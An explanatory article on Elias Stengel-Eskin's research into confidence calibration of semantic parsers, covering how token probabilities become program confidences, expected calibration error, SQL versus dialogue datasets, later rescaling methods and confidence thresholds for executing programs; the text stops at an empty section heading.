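# Elias Stengel-Eskin's research on confidence and calibration in semantic parsing

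## What semantic parsing is and how a parser's confidence is measured

Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. In executable semantic parsing, that representation is a program that a computer can run to answer a question or carry out a request. Digital assistants, robot interfaces and plain-English front ends to databases use such parsers. A neural parser outputs the program one token at a time (a token is one element of the program, such as a function name) and computes a probability for each token. Researchers can use these probabilities to derive a confidence between 0 and 1 for a single token or for the whole program. A parser is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

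Elias Stengel-Eskin, listed by UT Austin as an assistant professor of computer science, studied the calibration of such parsers as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. His CV names Benjamin Van Durme as his adviser there. Their November 2022 preprint, *Calibrated Interpretation*, both measured calibration and tested uses for it. They later split the manuscript, putting the measurements in the journal version of *Calibrated Interpretation* (September 2023) and the uses in a conference paper, *Did You Mean...?* (2023).

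Much of their work uses SMCalFlow, a dataset of calendar-assistant dialogues in which every user request comes with a program in the style of the programming language Lisp. For the question "Do I have anything going on tonight?" the program is, in shortened form:

`(Yield (> (size (QueryEventResponse.results (...))) 0L))`

The program is easiest to read from the inside out. The dots stand for a calendar search for events of any kind tonight, which Stengel-Eskin (2024) spelled out more fully in a workshop talk, *Confidence-based Rephrasing, Refinement, and Selection*. `QueryEventResponse.results` takes the list of events the search returns, `size` counts them, `>` compares the count with zero, and `Yield` returns the answer, which is true if there is at least one event. The parser's input includes both the current request and the previous turn of the dialogue, because a follow-up such as "and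 tomorrow?" can't be understood without the previous turn.

Spider, a dataset of English questions and SQL database queries, contains the question "What are the numbers of all flights coming from Los Angeles?" Its program is:

`SELECT flno FROM flight WHERE origin = "Los Angeles"`

This returns the `flno` column of the `flight` table for every row whose origin is Los Angeles. A parser can't tell from the question alone that this database abbreviates "flight number" to `flno`, so its input also includes the names of the tables and columns. The same question would need a different program for another database.

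Calibration matters in semantic parsing because the programs a parser produces can act on the world. *Research Statement* gives the example "Make a meeting with James and his manager", which leads to a program that looks up James in a database, looks up his manager, and adds both to an event. A mistake there may send an invitation to the wrong person, which is annoying but easy to undo. A robot's mistakes can be more serious. In the talk, Stengel-Eskin paired the instruction "let's drop it" with two possible actions, `drop_item()` and `do_nothing()`, and an agent that drops something fragile can't take the action back. If confidence is a good guide to correctness, a system can hold back or ask the user when confidence is low, and avoid unnecessary questions when it is high.

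They also had a methodological reason. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so it can only be measured as well as accuracy can, and accuracy is hard to measure for free text. A French sentence has many good translations, and the automatic scores researchers use to grade them are noisy substitutes for correctness. A program has a restricted vocabulary and strict syntax, so there are fewer ways to express the same thing, and in principle one can run it and check the result.

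In principle, because SMCalFlow comes without publicly available software for running its programs. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme therefore scored it by exact match: a prediction counts as correct only if it is identical to the reference program, the one that the dataset lists as the right translation. Exact match is strict. If the reference contains `x > 0 AND x < 5`, a parser that outputs `x < 5 AND x > 0` gets no credit, although the two conditions are logically the same. This matters for calibration as well as for accuracy, since a parser that is confident and right in substance will look overconfident. (SQL queries can run against real databases, which permits more lenient scoring and raises difficulties of its own.)

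### From token probabilities to a confidence

At every step, a neural parser computes a probability for each item in its vocabulary. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme take the highest of these probabilities as the parser's confidence at that step. They chose this simple estimator because earlier work had found it robust across many tasks.

Other researchers have instead trained an additional model to estimate whether a parse is correct. In a 2022 study of language models at Anthropic, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model its own finished answer or program, asked it to label the answer "True" or "False", and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme point out that this roughly doubles the computation, because the model has to process the program a second time, and that it suits prompted models better than models trained specifically for parsing. The parser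 already computes the highest probability at each step, so using that as the confidence takes no extra computation.

One complication is that most of these parsers don't output whole tokens. They output subwords, fragments that the model's tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) happens to have in its vocabulary. The talk gives the SQL keyword `SELECT` as an example. A parser may output it as three fragments, with these probabilities:

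| Fragment | Probability |
|---|---|
| S | 0.92 |
| EL | 0.31 |
| ECT | 0.85 |

The authors use the minimum, so `SELECT` gets a confidence of 0.31, whereas the mean would have given 0.69. They chose the minimum because one wrong fragment, such as "EL", makes the whole keyword wrong, however probable the other two are. They add that the choice makes little practical difference at this level, because few tokens consist of many fragments.

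Using a grammar to restrict a parser to valid programs can also change its confidence. The restriction sets the probability of every ungrammatical continuation to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. If the grammar ruled out alternatives to "EL" with a combined probability of 0.40, the rescaling would raise "EL" from 0.31 to 0.52 without any new information about the user's request. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme measured confidence without the grammar to avoid such distortions.

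### From tokens to a whole program

A system runs a program as a whole or not at all, so for safety the number that counts is the confidence of the whole program. To get it one has to combine the confidences of the tokens, and how one does this matters a great deal. Take a program of eleven tokens, ten of them at 0.99 and one at 0.40:

- the mean is 0.94
- the minimum is 0.40
- the product is 0.36.

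Averaging confidence over tokens almost completely hides a single low-confidence token, and the effect grows with the length of the program. The problem is worse for programs than for ordinary text because syntax determines so much of a program. Nearly every SQL query starts with `SELECT`, and closing parentheses in Lisp are mostly predictable, so a program always has many near-certain tokens that raise the average.

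Of the three, only the product is the model's own probability for the whole sequence, which is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme compare only the minimum and the mean, so their results leave open whether the product would have done better. In the example, the minimum and the product are nearly equal because almost all of the uncertainty is in one token. They differ more when the uncertainty is spread over many tokens. If each of a program's 100 tokens has a 99% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the whole program is right about 37% of the time. The product is then about 0.37, while the minimum is still 0.99. The minimum is therefore a reasonable estimate of the probability of success when programs fail at one or two identifiable points, but a poor one when many small risks add up.

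Single tokens and whole programs are scored under different conditions. For single tokens, the parser receives the correct preceding tokens from the reference program, regardless of what it would have output itself (a technique known as teacher forcing). Suppose that the parser, given the question about flights, starts with `SELECT DISTINCT flno` where the reference has `SELECT flno`. Every later token would then be one place off, and a position-by-position comparison would mark them all wrong because of one extra word. Teacher forcing replaces the mistake with the correct token, and the parser continues from there. Each token can then be compared fairly, which shows which functions or keywords the parser has trouble with.

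Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme compute a program's confidence from the tokens that the parser actually output, because a deployed parser has no reference program and its later tokens depend on its earlier mistakes. Token-level scores are instead computed with any earlier mistakes corrected, so a good token-level score does not guarantee a good sequence-level score.

### Expected calibration error

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so its accuracy is 0 or 1 and never 0.7. To compare confidence with accuracy one has to group predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) does this by sorting predictions into bins according to their confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and average accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

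$$\mathrm{ECE} = 100 \times \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|B_i|}{N} \, \bigl| \, \mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i) \, \bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_i|$ is the number of predictions in bin $i$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_i)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_i)$ is their average confidence. The published article uses $N$ for both the number of bins and the divisor, but the divisor has to be the number of predictions for the weights to add up to 1. The factor of 100 converts the result to percentage points, so an ECE of 8 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 8 percentage points on average, and a lower ECE is better.

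Suppose a parser makes 100 predictions. It makes 80 of them at a confidence of 0.95, and 72 of those are correct, an accuracy of 0.90. The gap is 0.05, and with a weight of 0.8 it contributes 0.04. It makes the other 20 at a confidence of 0.50, and 6 of those are correct, an accuracy of 0.30. This gap is 0.20, but its weight is only 0.2, so it also contributes 0.04. The sum is 0.08, so the ECE is 8 when expressed as a percentage.

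The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of each error, so an ECE of 8 may come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. Stengel-Eskin's plots of confidence against accuracy for each bin show the direction. They put confidence on the vertical axis, against the usual convention, so overconfident bins lie above the diagonal. A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence is higher for correct programs than for incorrect ones. A parser that is right 80% of the time and gives every program a confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of 0, but its confidence is useless for deciding which programs to run.

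The most troublesome part of ECE is the choice of bins, which can change the result for the same predictions. If 14 of the 20 doubtful predictions in the example were correct instead of 6, the parser would be overconfident by 0.05 on the large group and underconfident by 0.20 on the small one, and the ECE would still be 8. But if all 100 predictions were in a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.86, and the ECE would be 0. Wide bins let opposite errors cancel out. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE. In a bin with five predictions, one lucky guess raises the accuracy by 20 points, and the formula counts this noise as miscalibration.

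The published article deals with this by adaptive binning, a method of Ding and colleagues from 2020. The older approach fixes the number of bins in advance, which can leave some of them nearly empty, because confidences cluster: most tokens in a program are close to 1. Adaptive binning instead ties the number of predictions in a bin to the range of confidence that the bin covers. As Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme describe it, the method makes more bins where predictions are sparse, so that each covers a smaller range, and fewer where they are dense, so that the accuracy in each is a steadier estimate. The number of predictions per bin is

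$$n = 0.25 \left( \frac{Z_{\alpha/2}}{\varepsilon} \right)^2$$

where $Z_{\alpha/2}$ is a constant that depends on the desired level of statistical confidence (1.96 for 95%). The article describes $\varepsilon$ as a small value for numerical stability. The formula has the same shape as the textbook rule for how many yes-or-no observations one needs to estimate a proportion, and in that rule $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error. With a margin of 0.10 the rule asks for about 96 observations, and with 0.05 for about 384, so a halving of the margin quadruples the data. The authors found that the resulting ECE was not sensitive to the settings of the method.

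### What the choice of method does to the results

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme report sequence-level ECE on SMCalFlow for three parsers. BART-large (406 million parameters) and T5-large (770 million) are general-purpose language models, trained further on the dataset, that output the program as text. MISO (127 million) is a purpose-built parser that predicts the graph underlying the program. The last column gives the corresponding figures from the 2022 preprint.

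| Parser | Minimum (published) | Mean (published) | Minimum (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISO | 5.57 | 5.49 | 3.66 |
| BART-large | 6.23 | 16.85 | 5.23 |
| T5-large | 8.29 | 18.01 | 5.88 |

For BART-large and T5-large, using the mean adds about ten points of error, all of it overconfidence, as one would expect if near-certain tokens outweigh the doubtful ones. The authors therefore used the minimum for the rest of their work.

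For MISO the choice makes little difference, and the mean does slightly better. This is probably because MISO, as Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme note in the conference paper, does not output parentheses and other purely syntactic tokens, which the graph determines. Its average therefore leaves out many of the tokens that inflate the averages of the other two parsers. The researchers considered this an advantage of MISO for applications that need confidence scores, and they used MISO in their later experiments.

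The preprint's figures are harder to interpret. They are between 1.0 and 2.4 points lower than those in the later version, for the same three parsers, dataset and way of combining tokens. For MISO, the figure rises from 3.66 in the preprint to 5.57, an increase of about half. The change that Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme describe is in the binning. In the preprint, they used a fixed number of bins, 20 for tokens and 10 for whole programs, and acknowledged that ECE is sensitive to that number and that the largest bin dominates the result.

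Binning may not fully explain why the figures differ between the two versions. Retrained models or a different selection of test examples could also have changed the figures, and nothing in either version rules this out. The treatment of subwords cannot be responsible, because taking the minimum within each token and then across tokens always gives the lowest subword probability in the program, however the subwords are grouped.

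The two versions also differ on the effect of model size. In the published article, token-level calibration improves with size for the T5 models and worsens for the BART models, a split that the preprint did not report. Both versions rank MISO best and T5-large worst of the three parsers in the table, but the published gap between MISO and BART-large is only 0.66 points, smaller than the change in any of the three parsers' scores between versions. A difference of about one point of ECE is therefore a weak reason to prefer one parser to another. The ten-point penalty for using the mean is more reliable because it is several times larger than any change between the preprint and the article.

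## How well calibrated the parsers were, and why database queries were worse

The type of data made much more difference than the choice of parser. For the journal article, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme measured calibration on four English datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMCalFlow | Assistant dialogue | 108,753 | 12,271 | 13,496 |
| TreeDST | Assistant dialogue | 121,652 | 22,910 | 22,841 |
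| Spider | Database questions | 7,794 | 865 | 1,034 |
| CoSQL | Database dialogue | 6,598 | 745 | 1,007 |

TreeDST contains requests such as "I want to book a flight to Paris", paired with programs in the same Lisp-like format as SMCalFlow's. CoSQL uses the same 200 databases as Spider, but its questions are part of a conversation in which the system may ask what the user means.

The researchers fine-tuned (trained further on each dataset) three sizes of T5, from 60 to 770 million parameters, and two sizes of BART. They used MISO only for the dialogue datasets. For SQL they added Code-T5, a T5 model pre-trained on code from the web, where SQL is common. They also tested four Codegen models, with 350 million to 16 billion parameters, on SMCalFlow without fine-tuning. For each request, a search program added the five most similar training examples to the prompt.

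All the fine-tuned parsers had a low token-level ECE on the dialogue datasets. They were all substantially overconfident on the SQL datasets, and each was worse calibrated on CoSQL than on Spider, perhaps because CoSQL's conversations make the input more complex. The larger BART model had a higher ECE than the smaller one on dialogue but a lower ECE on SQL.

The Codegen models had a higher ECE on SMCalFlow than the fine-tuned parsers. Their ECE rose with model size up to 6 billion parameters and was slightly lower at 16 billion. The authors thought this might be the start of a U-shaped trend, but one slightly lower value is weak evidence for that. The comparison with the fine-tuned parsers does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the Codegen models also differ from T5 and BART in architecture and pre-training.

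BART-large and the Codegen models also had a spike of error at fairly high confidence. These models share a tokenizer, so Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme looked at which tokens fell into the affected bins. They found many frequent syntactic tokens, such as parentheses, `=` and `>`, and concluded that overconfidence on these was the likely cause. The spikes make calibration hard to repair. The usual method is to fit a function on held-out data that maps each confidence score to a more accurate one. Such functions normally keep predictions in the same order of confidence, so they can't correct a range in which accuracy falls as confidence rises.

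### Data size, unfamiliar questions and difficult queries

A shortage of training data is the simplest explanation for the SQL datasets' worse calibration, but it seems to account for only a small part of it. The SQL datasets have 14 to 18 times less training data than the dialogue datasets. To test the effect, the researchers trained T5-small on only the first 7,794 examples of SMCalFlow, the number available in Spider. Its ECE rose from 1.27 to 2.40, compared with 7.64 on Spider. On this evidence, the shortage accounts for 1.13 of the 6.37 points between the two datasets, less than a fifth. (These appear to be token-level figures, so they are not comparable with the whole-program figures for MISO, BART-large and T5-large.)

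The experiment equalizes the number of examples but not their variety. SMCalFlow's programs all draw on the same set of functions, whereas Spider has examples from many databases and tests parsers on ones absent from the training data. A parser may therefore learn more from 7,794 SMCalFlow examples than from as many Spider examples, and a larger SQL dataset covering more databases might help more than the experiment suggests.

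To measure how unfamiliar each test question was, they next trained a small language model from scratch on each dataset's training inputs and used it to compute the question's perplexity, which is high when the wording is unlike the training data. They then grouped the parsers' programs by confidence and compared average perplexity, confidence and accuracy in each group. On SMCalFlow, accuracy fell as perplexity rose, and confidence fell at about the same rate. On Spider, accuracy was only weakly related to perplexity, but confidence rose with it. The Spider parsers were thus most overconfident on the least familiar questions, where a user would most need a warning. Two of the Spider groups had very high perplexity because they contained many words absent from training, such as names of countries, but leaving out these groups did not change the pattern.

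This is a correlation across a few groups, and it doesn't show why the SQL parsers failed to lower their confidence. Later work on text-to-SQL has focused on finding better confidence scores and seems not to have tested this result.

Query difficulty also affected calibration. Spider's queries are labelled easy, medium, hard or extra hard according to the SQL functions they contain. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme computed the sequence-level ECE of T5-large, the best-calibrated of their SQL parsers, at each level, averaging over three training runs because some bins held few programs. ECE generally increased with difficulty and was about twice as high for extra-hard queries as for easy ones. Accuracy fell on harder queries, but confidence did not fall enough to match.

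### How much of the overconfidence comes from the scoring

Some apparent errors were correct programs. The SQL predictions with confidence above 0.5 included queries that differed from the reference only in using single instead of double quotation marks. Exact match counts these as wrong, although they return the same result.

SQL queries can be run, so the researchers also scored T5-base on the Spider test set by execution accuracy. Execution on a single database can be too lenient. For example, if the reference query returns nothing, any other query that returns nothing counts as correct. The researchers therefore used test suites (Zhong et al., 2020), which require a prediction to match the reference query's result on several databases chosen to expose differences. T5-base was still overconfident by this measure, but much less so than by exact match. Strict scoring therefore explains part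 of the problem on Spider, but it can't fully explain the gap between SQL and dialogue, since the dialogue parsers had a low ECE under exact match too.

There are also errors that neither method of scoring can resolve. One Spider question reads "List the number of different series names and contents in the TV Channel table." BART-large produced:

`SELECT count(DISTINCT series_name), content FROM tv_channel`

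The reference program is:

`SELECT count(DISTINCT series_name), count(DISTINCT content) FROM tv_channel`

BART-large's query fits the reading "[the number of different series names] and [contents]", while the reference query fits "the number of different [series names and contents]". Both are valid readings of the English, but the queries return different results, so the prediction also counts as wrong under execution accuracy.

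A parser can be well calibrated even on ambiguous sentences. If annotators chose each of two readings half the time, a parser that gave each a confidence of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated. A parser becomes less well calibrated when it gives 0.9 to one reading and the dataset lists the other. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme later introduced AmP, a dataset that pairs each ambiguous sentence with the programs for its different readings, so that one can check whether a model's probabilities reflect both. The large models they tested were poor at capturing both readings unless the prompt contained examples of each.

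Test suites are themselves an imperfect standard, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues show in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (September 2026). They ran four language models specialized in SQL on the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a variant of Spider. Two SQL experts judged the answers of two of the models without seeing the automatic verdicts. Of the answers that passed the test suites, the experts judged 17.7% wrong for one model and 15.1% for the other. Of those that failed, they judged only 36.8% and 36.3% wrong. One reason for the disagreement is faulty reference queries, which the researchers estimate affect 17.5% of the questions.

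Test suites therefore make a parser look worse than it is in some cases and better in others. Liu, Qiao and colleagues cite the 2023 comparison of exact match with execution accuracy and do not dispute it. But their results make it uncertain how much of T5-base's remaining overconfidence was real, and nobody has collected expert judgements for that parser.

### The HARD and EASY splits

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme used confidence to pick out difficult test examples in the dialogue datasets, where it was more reliable. They pooled the sequence-level confidences of MISO, BART-large and T5-large and set a threshold at the 25th percentile (0.86 for SMCalFlow and 0.85 for TreeDST). An example went into the HARD split if any parser's confidence fell below the threshold, and into the EASY split otherwise. HARD contains 40.38% of the SMCalFlow test set and 50.50% of the TreeDST test set. The table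 shows the share of the test set that each parser put into HARD and its exact-match accuracy on both splits, all in percent.

| Dataset | Parser | Share below threshold | Accuracy on HARD | Accuracy on EASY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMCalFlow | MISO | 33.31 | 53.43 | 96.05 |
| SMCalFlow | BART-large | 18.54 | 62.66 | 96.15 |
| SMCalFlow | T5-large | 23.15 | 60.28 | 96.25 |
| TreeDST | MISO | 18.58 | 80.32 | 94.42 |
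| TreeDST | BART-large | 44.50 | 84.97 | 98.67 |
| TreeDST | T5-large | 11.93 | 84.10 | 98.61 |

The HARD split of SMCalFlow is an unfair comparison for MISO, which scores 53.43% on it, much lower than the other parsers. Parsers make more mistakes when their own confidence is low, and about four fifths of the split was chosen because MISO's confidence was low. HARD includes nearly all the requests on which MISO had low confidence, but leaves out many that only BART-large would get wrong at high confidence. The split also magnifies differences between parsers. Weighting the two splits by size gives an overall accuracy of about 79% for MISO and 83% for BART-large, a gap of 4 points. The two are almost level on EASY, so nearly all of the gap comes from HARD, where it is 9 points.

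But selection can't fully explain the results. On TreeDST, most of the HARD examples were selected because BART-large had low confidence on them, yet BART-large still scored best on them. MISO may be the weaker parser on difficult requests. A fairer test of any of the three parsers would use a split based on the other two parsers' confidence.

### Rescaling the probabilities of large language models

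Researchers were trying to improve parsers' confidence estimates well before these measurements. In *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2018), Dong, Quirk and Lapata trained a separate model to predict confidence from features of the training data and from the effects of small disturbances to the parser. Later researchers have mostly worked with large language models and SQL, and many have first tried to correct the probabilities a model already supplies.

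The standard correction is Platt scaling. It converts a confidence $s$ into

$$s' = \mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(w_0 + w_1 \cdot \mathrm{logit}(s)\bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$, the sigmoid function reverses the logit, and one fits the weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ on held-out examples. With $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = 0.5$, for instance, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, extended this method with evidence from additional outputs. They generated 20 queries per question, split each into its clauses, and counted how often each clause of the chosen query appeared among the 20. In one example, a query selected a shipment number where the user wanted an invoice number, and the faulty `SELECT` clause had a frequency of only 0.15. A formula like the one above, with a weight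 for every type of clause, combines these frequencies with the model's probability. The researchers tested it on Spider and on BIRD, a benchmark with messier databases and more complex queries. Their ECE figures, converted here to the scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Model and dataset | Raw probability | Platt scaling | With clause frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B, Spider | 16.3 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 41.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
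| Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | 17.2 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BIRD | 23.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

The first column supports the 2023 finding that raw probabilities are poorly calibrated on SQL. It also fits the finding about few-shot models: T5 3B, fine-tuned on Spider, was far better calibrated than Llama 8B, which saw no examples, although both got about 74% of the queries right. But rescaling removed nearly all of that difference, so about a thousand labelled examples seem to be enough to make up for the lack of fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that, after rescaling, the link between difficulty and calibration was not consistent across models and datasets.

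Llama's calibration error of 41.6 also shows that overconfidence is not universal. A model that is right 74% of the time can be overconfident by at most 26 points, even if it gives every query a confidence of 1, so at least 15 points of the error must come from underconfidence. The likely reason is that the researchers measured confidence as the product of a query's token probabilities, which shrinks as queries get longer. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme had used the minimum token probability, which is never lower than the product.

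A low ECE after rescaling can also be misleading. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, measured how well token probabilities predicted which lines of generated Python code needed repair. For GPT-4o, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 29 to 1, but mainly by moving every confidence close to the average accuracy, so the rescaled confidences barely distinguish good lines from bad ones. For this reason, many later studies also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is chance). Platt scaling can't change the AUC because it preserves the order of the predictions. The clause frequencies do add information, and raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.78 for T5 3B on Spider.

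Gros and Devanbu also found that calibration depended on the data, as the 2023 study had reported. GPT-4o's raw ECE for lines of code was 4 on a set of short programming exercises and 54 on functions from real GitHub projects.

### Which tokens to count, and how to combine them

The 2023 study compared only the minimum and the mean of the token probabilities. Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, also tested the product and found that it worked better than both on Spider. With probabilities from Llama 8B, the AUC was 0.785 for the product, 0.689 for the minimum and 0.620 for the mean. The product also had the lowest ECE after rescaling. These results support preferring the minimum to the mean but revise the earlier conclusion that the minimum is the one to use.

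In their BIRD results, the product again had the highest AUC, at 0.746, but the mean (0.717) beat the minimum (0.667). After Platt scaling, the mean and minimum both had a lower ECE than the product. BIRD's queries are longer, so one low-confidence token may be a weaker indicator of whether the whole query is correct. Gros and Devanbu found that the minimum gave better raw calibration than the arithmetic or geometric mean on Python code, but that the choice hardly mattered after rescaling.

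Ramachandran and Sarawagi also asked models whether a finished query was correct, as Kadavath and colleagues had done. With Llama 8B on Spider, the answers were no better than chance (an AUC of 0.489). With Llama 70B, they were about as good as the product of token probabilities on Spider (0.804 against 0.797) and better on BIRD. Reading confidence from token probabilities, which takes less compute, therefore has a clear advantage only for the smaller model.

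Later work supports the suspicion that syntactic tokens distort confidence. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) designed a score that ignores tokens with no effect on a query's meaning, such as redundant parentheses and optional keywords. It also adds together the probabilities of equivalent alternatives, such as `select` and `SELECT`, so that splitting probability between them does not lower the score. For GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, averaging over all tokens gave an ECE of 19.0, while averaging under the new scheme gave 10.0. When the researchers removed one step at a time, calibration worsened most without the step that excludes uninformative tokens.

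The result also fits MISO's good score with the mean in 2023, since MISO outputs no purely syntactic tokens. But on Spider's shorter queries, Entezari Maleki and colleagues got better results from the product, even when they selected which tokens to include. They did not test the minimum.

### Agreement among samples

Some commercial models don't come with access to their token probabilities. One can still estimate such a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times, running the resulting queries, and taking the share that return the same result. Entezari Maleki and colleagues found this the best of the methods that don't need token probabilities, with an ECE of 20.7 for GPT-4o-mini on BIRD. When they prompted the model for a numerical confidence instead, the ECE was 52.0.

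Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a confidence score that their company, Numberz.ai, had designed for a commercial system. The score combined several automatic checks with agreement among five answers from GPT-5.1. On Spider its AUC was only 0.566, while agreement alone reached 0.749. Averaging agreement with GPT-5.1's estimate of the probability that the answer was right raised the AUC to 0.837. For these figures, GPT-5.4 decided which answers were correct. The gain from averaging was smaller when the researchers compared query results instead.

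Agreement between samples is a poor sign of correctness when a model makes the same mistake every time. Venkat and Anjali give the example of a company that stopped filling in a table's location column years ago and now records the state in the first letters of each site's identifier. Asked how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical, a model writes a sensible query on the location column and gets 2, but the correct answer is 213. All five samples may well agree on 2, because nothing in the question or the column names indicates that the identifier contains the state.

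## Using a confidence threshold to decide what to execute

The simplest way to use a parser's confidence is to set a threshold. The system executes a program if its confidence reaches the threshold and refuses it otherwise. The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to execute a wrong program compared with refusing a correct one. In their 2022 preprint, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme refer to Horvitz's decision rule for making this choice, from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

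Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described LookOut, a scheduling assistant for the email program Outlook. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want an appointment, then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. To decide whether the system should act, Horvitz gave a utility (a number for how good the result is) to each of the four combinations of whether the system acts and whether the user wants it to. The best option has the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In the 2024 talk, Stengel-Eskin applied this scheme to the choice between `drop_item()` and `do_nothing()`.

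### The break-even confidence

The four utilities reduce to two costs. $C_w$ is how much worse it is to execute a wrong program than to refuse it, and $C_r$ is how much worse it is to refuse a correct program than to execute it. If a program is correct with probability $p$, executing it has an expected loss of $(1-p)\,C_w$ and refusing it has an expected loss of $p\,C_r$. The two are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_r}$$

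and executing is better whenever $p$ is higher than this. With costs of 9 and 1, the break-even confidence is 0.9. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Horvitz also considered asking the user first. Suppose that a question costs 0.2 and that the user always answers correctly, so the system ends up executing the correct programs and refusing the wrong ones. With the same costs of 9 and 1, the expected losses are:

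| Probability that the program is correct | Execute | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Asking is best when confidence is between 0.2 and about 0.98. If the penalty for asking were above 0.9, asking would never be worthwhile, because either executing or refusing would always have an expected penalty at least as low.

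The table also shows the harm of overconfidence. Suppose a parser reports 0.92 confidence for programs that are right only 70% of the time. A system that can't ask will execute them, since 0.92 is above the break-even point, and lose 2.7 on average, when refusing would lose only 0.7. If the system can ask, this overconfidence does no harm, because asking is best at both 0.70 and 0.92. But if the parser reported 0.99 for these programs, the system would still execute them.

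Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to take a wanted action is worse when the user is in a hurry. For a parser, the harm from a mistake also depends on the program. A wrong calendar search wastes a few seconds, while a wrong invitation goes to other people, so it makes sense to require more confidence before sending an invitation.

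### Coverage, risk and the F scores

In their conference paper, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme used two measures, coverage and risk, instead of assigning costs. Both come from research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. Coverage, the share of inputs for which the system executes a program, measures usability. Risk, the share of executed programs that are incorrect, measures safety. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the parser's confidence tends to be higher for correct programs.

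To combine the two concerns in one number, they used F scores. These depend on precision $P$, which is 1 minus the risk, and recall $R$, the share of all correct programs that the system executes:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

F1 (with $\beta = 1$) gives precision and recall equal weight, while F0.5 favors precision, and so safety, by a factor of two. As an example, take 100 programs of which 80 are correct, and a threshold that 70 of them reach, 63 of those being correct:

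| | Execute everything | Use the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Risk | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| F0.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Total loss at costs of 9 and 1 | 180 | 80 |

By F1, executing everything is better, although it costs more than twice as much.

### The tuned threshold of 0.40

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme ran MISO on the full SMCalFlow validation set and tried every threshold from 0.00 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. They chose 0.40, which gave the highest F1. On the 100 doubtful programs in their later user study, this threshold cut wrong executions by 76% but also blocked about half of the correct programs. They did not recommend it for general use, since the right balance depends on the task.

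Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly assuming how bad each kind of error is. We can work out these assumptions for a threshold tuned on F1. F1 equals twice the number of correct programs executed, divided by the number of programs executed plus the number of correct programs overall. Executing one more program, correct with probability $p$, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $p$ is greater than half the current F1. F1 can't exceed 1, so the best threshold by this measure is never above 0.5 for a calibrated parser.

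By the break-even formula, a threshold of 0.5 or less means that a wrong execution is no worse than refusing a correct program. At 0.40, it is only two thirds as bad. That weighting may suit a calendar assistant, but it is odd for the robots that motivate the paper's concern with safety. F0.5 was reported but not used for tuning. Tuning on it could have given a threshold of up to 0.8, at which a wrong execution is four times as bad as refusing a correct program.

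The threshold of 0.40 is close to what the formula predicts. MISO gets about 79% of test programs right, so executing everything gives an F1 of about 0.88, and the best threshold for a calibrated parser of that accuracy would be at least 0.44. The remark in the conference paper that raising the threshold further "would decrease safety" is probably a slip, because a higher threshold can't increase the number of wrong programs executed. It would lower F1 by refusing more correct ones.

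### Does a threshold need calibration?

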